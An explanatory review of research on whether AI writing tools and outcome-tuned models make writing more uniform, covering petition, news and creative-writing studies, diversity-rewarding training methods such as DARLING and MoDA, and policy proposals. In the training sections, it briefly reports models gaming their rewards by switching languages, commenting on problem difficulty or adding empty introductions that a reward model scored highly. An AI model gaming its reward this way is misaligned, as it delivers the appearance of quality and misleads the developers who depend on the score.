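The rise of 0.056 is an average over all pairs of petitions, including many written without AI. By the last week of the gap, the researchers' detector classed 67.9% of petitions in the three countries as AI-written, compared with 27.7% in Australia, where people could still use ChatGPT. If only pairs of AI-written petitions became more alike, those pairs would need to be about 0.15 more similar than other pairs to produce this rise. Length could account for some of the rise, since petitions became half as long again and longer texts may score as more similar whatever their wording.

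The tool almost certainly caused the change in style. Every user's request went to the same model, with the same hidden instructions. The share of petition titles containing the word "implement" jumped from less than 1% to 4% or 5%, in October in the three countries and around December in Australia. Petitions in Britain, Canada and Australia also began to use more American spelling. When Change.org briefly switched to a different model in mid-2024, petition lengths fell sharply.

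A metric may also have helped shape the tool. Between April and September 2023, Change.org ran A/B tests on some users, and the style of petitions fluctuated as the company tried different prompts. Corpus and colleagues do not say how the company chose the winning prompt. If Change.org kept the prompt whose petitions attracted the most signatures, that was outcome tuning. It may instead have kept the prompt that led the most people to finish a petition, which would measure only what writers did. Either way, one company chose for everyone, so the study shows the effect of a shared tool but can't show what happens when many organisations tune separately.

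### Why better petitions did no better

Before the tool arrived, longer petitions with more complex and varied language tended to attract more support. The tool gave petitions all of these features. Fourteen graduate students who rated a sample of 417 petitions also found the newer ones better written and more persuasive.

Corpus and colleagues found no increase in support for petitions. They estimate that access to the tool lowered the share of petitions with at least one comment in 30 days by 2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to +1.3). The share that reached ten signatures did not rise either, and it fell in some versions of the analysis. The number of people writing petitions was roughly in line with the earlier trend, so an influx of less skilled writers is unlikely to explain these results.

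One reason could be that length was only a sign of something else, such as the author's commitment. Suppose half of all authors are committed. They write long petitions, share them with everyone they know and get a comment 50% of the time. The other half write a few lines, tell nobody and get a comment 20% of the time. Long petitions then do much better because they are shared, and the extra words have no effect. If a tool makes every petition long, the overall rate stays at 35%, and length no longer predicts which petitions get a comment.

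The students' ratings fit this account. Petitions from before the launch were more likely to get a comment if they had higher marks for writing, while later petitions with higher marks were slightly less likely to get one.

This matters more for outcome tuning than the missing signatures do. A reward model trained on the old petitions would have learned to favour long, complex text, and any campaign group that trained on similar records would have pushed its writing in the same direction. The groups' writing could have grown more alike without winning any extra support. Loghmani's example of the luxury villa advertised as "affordable" involves the same error, but it might have affected only one firm. Many organisations could make the mistake about length, because committed people probably write more on most sites, though randomised tests protect against it.

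Corpus and colleagues offer three other explanations. The drafts may have been polished but short on substance, and petition titles did become slightly less concrete after the launch. Readers may have suspected AI and trusted the petitions less, although Change.org did not tell them that a petition might be AI-written. Authors may have felt that an AI draft was less their own and done less to promote it, which would hurt because petitions depend on people sharing them. The study's evidence isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. The third is close to the example of committed authors, except that the tool would reduce commitment as well as hide it.

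People who wrote more than one petition provide only partial evidence of the tool's effect. Among those who gained access to it between their first and second petitions, the share of petitions that received a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. But people who had access both times also did significantly worse on their second petition, so the drop may be due more to a general decline on second petitions than to AI.

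Poor results have not made the tool less common. By early 2026, some visitors to Change.org's home page could start a petition only through the AI tool. A company can spread one style across a whole site because the tool saves people effort, even if readers don't respond to the style.

### What happens when a model edits

Many people write their own text and ask a model to tidy it up. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of editing makes writing more uniform. The paper, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, covers more than 880,000 texts across three studies. It includes an experiment and an analysis of trends over time, and the experiment provides much stronger evidence than the trend analysis.

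The researchers took 1,000 stories from Reddit and 1,000 computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT's release. GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 each rewrote them under neutral instructions, such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. The researchers then scored every text for the complexity of its writing and compared how widely the scores varied before and after the rewriting.

They report statistically significant reductions in variance of 21% to 50%. Because variance is the average squared distance from the mean, these figures correspond to a fall of about 11% to 29% in the typical distance from the mean. Not every combination of model and instruction reduced variance. Llama's grammar corrections made the papers more varied in complexity, with variance rising from 0.0090 to 0.0111.

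The rewriting left the subject of each text almost unchanged. The cosine similarity between the original and rewritten versions was above 0.95 in 87% of cases. This is weaker evidence that the ideas stayed the same, because a cautious claim and a confident claim about the same result might also score above 0.95.

Editing also removed clues about who had written a text. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict an author's age group, politics and personality from original writing. The programs were less accurate on the rewritten versions for every trait. For age, the score dropped from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 expected by chance. The programs also more often misclassified authors as older and as Democrats. The models were therefore making people's writing resemble that of a particular kind of author, which a fall in variance alone would not reveal.

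This effect comes from shared tools, because no audience scored the rewritten texts and nobody chose the instructions based on their results. It appeared with models from three developers, so changing supplier might not restore the variety. However, the researchers measured the variance of each model's rewrites separately, which leaves open whether the three models pulled the texts towards the same style. All three models are also old by 2026 standards.

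### Has published writing already converged?

Sourati and colleagues tracked the monthly variance in writing complexity in Reddit stories, computer science papers and local news articles from the US site Patch. The data run from January 2018 to November 2024, or to November 2023 for Patch. In all three sources, variance was lower or fell more steeply after ChatGPT's release.

There was no comparison group without access to ChatGPT, so the argument depends mostly on timing, which fits imperfectly. The papers' variance had been falling for years before the release, although it fell faster afterwards. Patch's variance dropped suddenly at the release, when few reporters could have started using ChatGPT. The variance of Reddit stories declined gradually, as one would expect if people took up AI over time.

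The researchers also tested whether the share of AI-written texts in earlier months helped predict the variance better than the variance's own past values alone. It did for Reddit and the papers, but not significantly for Patch. Sourati and colleagues suggest that editors may protect news sites from the effect. Even the positive result for Reddit is fragile, because the test used 20 months of history for each series but had only about 60 months of data, and ChatGPT had been available for just 24 months when the data ended. These results are consistent with AI making published writing more uniform, but they would not establish it without the experiment, and they provide no evidence about the role of metrics.

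#### New words in 34 languages

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, first identified words that a model overuses. For each language, Juzek gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021, then compared its endings with the real ones. In English, a form of "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

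Juzek then tracked the 20 most overused words in each language in published news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, they became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight, with an average rise of 15.1%. The frequency of a matched set of words, which the model and people used about equally often, fell by 4.5%. The largest increase was in Romanian, at 88.9%, followed by German at 70.8%.

The matched words make it less likely that a general change in news coverage produced the rise. But more AI-favoured words do not necessarily mean less variety. Suppose reporters introduce quotations with "say" 99% of the time and "emphasize" 1% of the time. If "emphasize" rises to 10%, the effective number of verbs rises from 1.06 to 1.38. Variety would start to fall only if "emphasize" passed 50%. Juzek notes that an earlier study of English news found more AI-style vocabulary but no clear evidence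 of homogenization.

Juzek's data show different languages moving in a similar direction. German and Romanian newspapers have few readers in common, so a shared tool is a better explanation than shared audience taste. A shared metric is harder to rule out, since most news sites count clicks. But the words came from a general-purpose model completing sentences, and it is hard to see why clicks would favour verbs for emphasizing in two dozen languages.

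### Experiments with writers

Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the best-known laboratory experiment on what happens when people can choose whether to use a model's ideas. They randomly assigned people to write a short story with no AI, with the option of one idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. The ideas helped the less creative writers most, but stories by people with access to AI resembled one another more than those by people without it, Tech Brew (2024) reports. The increase in similarity was slight, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's comparison of four such studies.

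A follow-up experiment, *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation*, gave writers plots that a model had produced while playing ten different characters. Access to these more varied plots need not reduce the variety of the stories. The loss of variety in the original experiment therefore seems to come from the similarity of the suggestions rather than from the use of suggestions in general. Both experiments studied a shared tool and did not vary the writers' goals, whereas Jo and Raghavan did so by paying for either originality or quality.

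De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies that compared people working with AI to people working without it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as d = 0.334, so AI raised similarity by about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow bell curves, a random piece of AI-assisted work would resemble its peers more than a random unassisted piece resembles its own about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. De Rooij and Biskjaer call the effect small and found no sign that selective publication explains it.

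The homogenizing effect was larger when the task was narrower. In *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, Dolan (2026) reports that people who proposed improvements to public transport converged more than people who listed unusual uses for a paperclip. Product descriptions are probably closer to the transport task, because a product such as a kettle has few features worth mentioning. If so, an average over all tasks may understate the risk for marketing.

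In some of the 19 studies, people also did a new task after they had stopped using AI, and their work was still more alike. This matters for premise 5, which is more plausible if people carry a model's habits into what they write unaided. But de Rooij and Biskjaer had few studies of this kind, and few that compared published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became widespread, so they describe both sets of results as preliminary.

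Variety can also fall without anyone's ideas getting worse. An earlier review, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found almost no average difference in creativity between AI's ideas and people's, though people did clearly better in creative writing.

#### What marketing data could add

Petitions, stories and news differ from the advertising and product listings that firms tune. Researchers can study marketing directly by using Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023. With the same method as the Change.org study, they can compare posts by Italian businesses with posts by similar businesses in countries where ChatGPT was still available. If Italian posts became more varied during the ban and more alike when it ended, ChatGPT would be the likely reason.

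Even a clear result from the ban would concern the shared tool rather than the metrics, because Italian businesses went on counting clicks and sales throughout. To test the metrics, firms would have to keep their models while some of them changed what they reward. Meta's AdLlama trial came close to this, but Jiang and colleagues did not measure similarity.

### How far could writers converge?

Most of these studies cover two years or less, so they can't say whether writing will keep converging or settle down. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* works out what would happen under some simple assumptions. Each writer has a preferred style, and each time they write they move part of the way towards a mixture of that style and the assistant's. In the long run,

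writer's style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the writer conforms. Two writers with the same λ end up with 1 − λ of their original difference, so a shared assistant makes them identical only if they conform completely.

Suppose one writer likes to use bullet points in 20% of texts and another in 80%. Their assistant uses them in 60%, and both writers have λ = 0.5. The table compares three kinds of assistant.

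| Assistant | First writer | Second writer | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 60 |
| Shared and never retrained | 40% | 70% | 30 |
| Shared and retrained on both writers' texts | 35% | 65% | 30 |
| Personalised | 27.5% | 72.5% | 45 |

Retraining a shared assistant on what two writers produce with it shifts the point they converge toward from around the assistant's 60% to around their own average of 50%, but does not bring them any closer together. This is surprising because people often fear that training AI on AI-assisted text will make writing ever more uniform. The result depends on both writers conforming equally.

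The personalised assistant in the table gets two-thirds of its feedback from the writer's own texts and one-third from everyone's. If a share ρ of the feedback comes from the writer, personalisation leaves a fraction (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ) of the original gap. When ρ = 1, each assistant eventually learns its owner's style and the whole gap remains.

#### Why writers may conform too much

The paper then asks how much writers would choose to conform. A writer gains from using the assistant's familiar style, with weight b, but pays a cost c for abandoning their own and gains θ from standing out. If all writers have the same weights and b is greater than θ, each chooses

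λ = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

When one writer conforms, everyone else also loses something to stand out from, and the writer has no reason to consider that loss. The best level of conformity for the group comes from the same formula with 2θ in place of θ, or is zero if b is below 2θ. With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, writers choose λ = 2/3 and keep a third of what makes their style distinctive, but all of them would be better off with λ = 1/2, keeping half. A writer who refuses to conform still suffers, because there is less variety around them.

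If nobody values being distinctive, θ is zero and there is no such loss. This may be true of safety instructions or delivery notices, where readers benefit from a common format and few authors care about having a voice.

This is also the only research here that can represent both a shared tool and a shared reward. The assistant is the tool, and b could stand for extra clicks. But b rewards only closeness to the assistant's style, so the tool and the reward always push writers toward the same style. Representing a firm whose customers prefer something the assistant rarely writes would require a different model.

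The prediction that writers stop converging depends on their preferences never changing. If the two writers instead came to prefer whatever they had last settled on, a gap of 60 points would shrink to 30, then 15, then 7.5. There is little evidence on which is closer to the truth. Studies of people who had stopped using AI suggest that they keep some of the habits they picked up from it. On Change.org, however, petitions got shorter when the company briefly changed its model, which suggests that much of their style came from the AI's drafts rather than from what users had learned.

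### Why variety might recover

The model also leaves out the phrases that writers pick up from friends, books and colleagues, and the new ones that some of them invent. If these sources keep adding variety, they can offset a steady pull towards one style. A fall in variety after ChatGPT's release could therefore be a one-time drop rather than the start of a continuing decline. Recommender systems offer some encouragement, since early simulations predicted growing uniformity but later systems at Netflix spread viewing more widely.

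People may also avoid AI's style once they can recognise it. Words such as "delve" became so associated with ChatGPT that using them can make a reader suspicious. Juzek cites research that found the most conspicuous AI words became less common after they attracted public attention.

This defence has limits because people can avoid only what they notice. Juzek adds that other words favoured by language models continued to spread. Few readers would spot a 15% rise in verbs for emphasizing, and they are even less likely to notice that several petitions make the same argument in the same order. Avoidance can also reduce variety if everyone drops the same words and puts nothing new in their place.

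Outcome tuning could speed up this reaction. If shoppers began to skip listings that sounded like AI, a model trained on fresh clicks would learn to drop the offending phrases, even if nobody at the shop had noticed them. But shoppers everywhere would probably dislike much the same phrases, so every shop's model would drop them at about the same time. The models might then converge on the same replacements, as they did when Parikh asked for something other than the obvious answer.

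## Ways to keep variety while tuning for results

A single shop can't restore variety to a whole market by changing its own style, and it may lose money by trying. Suppose 1,000 shops can each gain £100 a month by switching to the most clickable style. Each switch also makes listings overall a little duller, which costs the 1,000 shops £300 a month between them, or 30p each. A shop that switches is £99.70 better off, so they all switch. Each then gains £100 but loses £300, leaving it £200 a month worse off. If the loss falls on readers instead of shops, the shops have even less reason to avoid switching.

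A large vendor has more reason than a single shop to care about variety. If one company's model writes for 400 of the shops and the company takes a share of their sales, each switch costs its clients £120 in total, more than the £100 the switch earns. Meta is closer to this position than a single shop is, and its researchers list the diversity of the ads users see as unfinished work. A small firm has its own reason to be different if shoppers see its listings beside similar ones, or if its customers have unusual tastes or tire of its usual formula.

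### Rewarding difference as well as quality

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, built variety into the reward itself. Their method, DARLING, has a model write eight answers to each prompt. A classifier trained on human judgments decides which answers mean the same thing, and each answer earns

reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ from it

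Suppose a model writes seven funny kettle listings with a quality score of 0.9 and one technical listing with a score of 0.6. Each funny listing differs from only one of the other seven, so it gets a reward of 0.9 × 1/7, or about 0.13. The technical listing differs from all of them and gets the full 0.6. Training therefore makes technical listings more common, and their advantage shrinks as they spread. Without a KL penalty, the two styles get the same average reward when 40% of listings are technical. Average quality is then 0.78, which is 13% lower than the 0.9 it would be if every listing were funny.

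In Li and colleagues' tests, variety mostly came without that drawback. They trained each of two Llama models twice on 10,000 requests that people had made to chatbots, once with DARLING and once with a reward for quality alone. The table shows how many answers with different meanings each model gave per request in one test, and how often it won a comparison judged by GPT-4o in another.

| Llama model | Further training | Distinct answers | Comparisons won |
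|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | None | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| 8 billion weights | Quality alone | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| 8 billion weights | DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| 70 billion weights | None | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| 70 billion weights | Quality alone | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| 70 billion weights | DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Li and colleagues attribute the gain in quality to exploration, because a model that keeps trying different answers can find better ones. On one set of harder requests, DARLING did slightly worse than training on quality alone, winning 31.1% of comparisons compared with 33.9%, though the margins of error overlap.

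In one example, the larger model answered Amazon all four times it was asked where to look first for a leather wallet. After DARLING training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. If many shoppers used such an assistant, that change would affect which shops got customers.

How difference is measured matters a great deal. Rewarding unusual four-word sequences instead of different meanings gave only 3.59 distinct answers from the smaller Llama model. On maths problems, a model learned to earn the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. Standard GRPO training also divides rewards by their spread, which can magnify differences that are only noise. Leaving out that step raised DARLING's distinct answers from 3.35 to 5.49. Click predictions are very noisy, so a firm that tunes to clicks might benefit from the same change.

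#### One model with six roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method called MoDA, which trains one model to play several numbered roles. The instructions say only "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on up to six, and the model learns to answer differently in each role. Leaving out the role gives a single ordinary answer. Apart from weights and some penalties for length, formatting and switching languages, the reward is

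quality + gate × distance to the most similar other answer

The gate is 1 if an answer's quality passes a threshold and 0 if it doesn't, so a bad answer gets no credit for being unusual. For each request, the threshold is the lowest score among five answers from the untrained model, plus a set fraction of the spread in their scores. Comparing each answer with the one most similar to it prevents one very odd reply from making five near-copies look varied.

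The researchers tested MoDA mainly on Qwen3-8B. In 100 requests for a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, up from 18 before training. On open-ended requests not used in training, the average distance between its answers rose from 0.132 to 0.482. Without roles, its average accuracy on seven standard tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%.

Quality fell when the model used its roles. In a version that reasons before answering, the quality score on one test of varied writing fell from 4.90 to 3.39. For another model, GLM-4-9B, it fell from 4.14 to 2.70, partly because the model had learned to add empty introductions that its reward model scored highly. The team also retrained Qwen3-8B with DARLING and got weaker results than Li and colleagues had with Llama. Accuracy on the standard tests fell to 57.9% with one set of training data and stayed about level at 62.7% with another.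 Researchers have less reason to perfect a rival's method than their own, but the difference suggests that a firm can't count on gaining variety without losing performance.

Rewarding variety alone works badly. Without its quality reward, MoDA produced more varied answers than any other version, but accuracy collapsed when the model used its roles. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports a related failure in models trained to choose among options with stated probabilities. Rewarding only diversity raised the median error from 0.477 without training to 0.663. A shop that wants 80% of its listings to be plain needs to reward that mix, because a general bonus for variety would push the listings towards equal shares.

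A less specific reward may also preserve variety. Karouzos and colleagues studied several RL-Zero models, which skip instruction tuning. The one rewarded for following instructions about a text's form kept 99% of the original variety on average, while the one rewarded for working code kept 88%. By analogy, a shop could reward any listing that is accurate, clear and short, but it would lose some of the clicks it was tuning for.

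### Two models with the same five styles

DARLING and MoDA compare a model's answers only with that model's other answers. Suppose two shops use such a method, and each shop's model divides its listings equally among plain, funny, technical, poetic and chatty styles. The effective number of styles is 5 for each model and also 5 for the two combined, and the distance between the models is zero. If the second shop's model used five other styles instead, shoppers would see ten styles across the two shops, but each model would still score 5, so scoring one model at a time can't distinguish these cases.

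Such training can even make two shops more alike. If one shop always wrote plain listings and the other always wrote technical ones, their styles would never match. If both rotate through the same five styles, a random listing from one shop matches the style of a random listing from the other 20% of the time. Shoppers also might not see the variety, because a shop usually publishes one listing per product. If both shops generate five drafts and publish the one with the most predicted clicks, they could both publish the funny one every time.

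A shop could instead reward drafts for differing from its rivals' published listings, as long as the drafts meet a quality threshold like MoDA's. But if several shops did this at once, they might all move to the same alternative, just as nearly all of Parikh's models replaced ketchup with mustard.

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) examines variety within groups of small models that retrain on their collective output. It counts the effective number of different models in each group. The models differ because they were trained on different data. Firms could copy this approach by training on their own records or their staff's writing, although strong tuning to the same reward could still remove any differences that affect the score.

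### What a changed prompt can do

Training is expensive, so it matters to small firms whether a prompt can do the same job. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They asked for metaphors about 12 topics, first with a plain request and then with five other wordings. These included asking for originality and telling the model to avoid what most models would say or to write as a poet "known for startling, unexpected imagery". Each model answered each version 50 times.

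All five wordings raised diversity on most measures. The poet prompt had the largest effect, though the size of that effect varied. The table shows the effective rank averaged over the 12 topics. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which a set of embeddings varies.

| What the researchers compared | Plain prompt | Poet prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the same model | 17.4 | 28.9 | +66% |
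| The 15 models' average answers | 6.47 | 8.14 | +26% |
| All answers together | 43.7 | 120.2 | +175% |

The smallest gain was in how much the models differed from one another, and it disappeared when the researchers measured average dissimilarity instead. For shops using different models, this is the most important result. If they all adopted the poet prompt, each shop's drafts would vary more, but one shop's drafts might be hardly easier to tell from another's.

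The prompts also varied the wording more than the ideas. Claude Fable 5 sorted the answers by their core idea, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet prompt, which could easily be chance. Among the answers Claude could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest prompts, but the share of answers it couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the metaphors were any good.

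#### Must training change?

The experiment was part of Schaeffer and colleagues' dispute with Jiang and colleagues, who wrote *Artificial Hivemind*. *Artificial Hivemind* tested min-p sampling, a way of choosing each token that its inventors said would increase variety, and found that 81% of pairs of answers from the same model still had a similarity above 0.7. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Jiang's team concluded that developers needed to find solutions in training.

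Schaeffer and colleagues make three objections. First, the failure of one sampling method is not evidence about other methods, such as prompting. Second, the paper offered no evidence that changing the training would work. Third, min-p may never have increased variety, because a reanalysis of the human ratings its inventors collected found no advantage over ordinary sampling.

The revised *Artificial Hivemind* paper takes a softer position, calling methods applied after training "an important part of the solution" and training another crucial part. Its remaining argument is that users shouldn't have to choose the right settings themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a provider can change the prompt for everyone without users doing anything.

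DARLING and MoDA supply some of the missing evidence that training can help. MoDA's answers were 77% further apart than those of the same base model given the numbered roles without training. A firm can use prompting and training together, since it can change a prompt right away and test the effect on sales before deciding whether to pay for training.

### Making firms differ from one another

Other measures aim to preserve differences between deployers, and are supported mainly by theory and indirect evidence. One is to use a separate reward for each audience. Jiang and colleagues warn that current methods tend to assume a single standard of quality, even where people disagree about which answers are good.

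Using a separate reward for each customer group can improve results as well as keep variety. Suppose 60% of a shop's visitors click funny listings 4% of the time and technical ones 2% of the time, while the other 40% do the reverse. If the shop tunes its model to all visitors' clicks together, the model writes funny listings, which get a click rate of 3.2%. With a separate reward for each group, the rate is 4%. However, the shop needs to know which group each visitor belongs to, and each reward model has less data to learn from. If every shop divides its customers in the same way, the market gains only one extra style.

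Longer-term metrics could help when customers tire of a formula. A shop that tunes its model for repeat purchases would notice if regular customers stopped coming back, which it couldn't see from click counts. Spotify users with more varied listening stayed longer, though variety may not have been the reason. But repeat purchases are rarer than clicks and take longer to happen, and they don't measure the harm a shop's sameness does to anyone else.

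A third option is to keep testing styles that the model rarely writes. Suppose a shop gets a million views a month and shows untried styles in 5% of them. If its usual listings have a click rate of 3.1% and the new ones average 2.1%, the overall rate falls to 3.05%, a loss of 500 clicks a month. If the shop uses all those views to test one promising style with a true rate of 3.3%, it needs about 40 days for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A shop with a tenth of the traffic would need more than a year. The new listings would also have to come from people or another model.

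Unlike its individual sellers, a marketplace can see all the listings. It could calculate the effective number of styles among kettle listings and reserve some places on the first page for rarer ones. The better position would earn rare styles more clicks, and separately tuned models would learn to write them. The marketplace would change every seller's reward without modifying their models itself. Sellers might respond with superficial differences, as models did when Li and colleagues rewarded unusual phrases. Spreading attention more evenly can also discourage specialists, as Hron and colleagues showed with a model of creators, so a marketplace would need to test such a target before relying on it.

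### Policy proposals and who chooses

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, proposes making variety targets a legal requirement for AI systems with a large cultural reach. The proposed diversity index is

min(1, entropy of AI-made work / entropy of human-made work)

where entropy is the logarithm of the effective number of kinds. If human listings were spread evenly over eight styles and AI listings over four, the index would be ln 4 / ln 8, or 0.67. A minimum of 0.8 would require an effective number of about 5.3.

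If the rule applied to each system separately, every vendor could meet this target with the same six styles. The index could also improve while culture got worse. If human writers dropped to four styles too, it would rise from 0.67 to 1 with no change in the AI's output. Sahoo recognises this second problem and suggests updating the minimum as human work changes. The paper also proves that a minimum above zero prevents complete uniformity, but a very low minimum would still allow almost everything to look the same. The paper reports no trial of the scheme.

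Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) recommend changes to how developers build general models. According to USC Dornsife, Daryani and colleagues recommend training on more material from different languages and cultures, involving outside experts and cultural communities in later training, and judging answers by several cultural standards instead of a single Western one. Grimmett, also writing for USC, reports that Sourati and colleagues want more real-world diversity in training data, partly because they expect it to improve chatbots' reasoning.

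*Beyond Automation* (2025) recommends requiring AI systems to offer several styles and adding creativity tests to training, so that new models don't become less original. *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands* (2025) calls for a "cultural distance audit" that would check classroom tools against local languages, curricula and knowledge before schools use them.

These proposals mostly address the shared model, so outcome tuning may undo their effects. When Li and colleagues trained their smaller Llama model on quality alone, it lost more than half of its distinct answers. A developer could release a more varied model, and its customers could then tune the variety away. An audit would therefore need to cover the tuned versions whose output people read.

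All of these methods also depend on deciding what counts as variety. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* argues that diversity has no meaning without a context, so the people affected must say which differences matter to them. In the paper's example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for a love story about a nurse and by default wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. Stories that began with a male nurse included more same-sex couples. A thousand of the default stories could vary widely in vocabulary and plot, and someone who measured only those would miss how rarely the nurse was a man.

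Sahoo would give the choice to citizens' assemblies, with members drawn by lot and guaranteed places for minority communities. The assemblies' decisions would bind regulators, but they would meet on 18-month cycles, which is slow compared with Baidu's daily retraining. To address this, Sahoo would require approval before companies launch new kinds of AI application, but a company could still keep retuning an application after approval.

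Sahoo also warns that asking what a community values can freeze a culture its members are still arguing about, and that organised groups could take control of the assemblies. Regular renewal and rotating membership would reduce but not remove these risks. A community might also choose more AI-made culture, even if the index then fell. Sahoo would respect that choice while keeping the means to reverse it, and calls this "a genuine tension without clean resolution".
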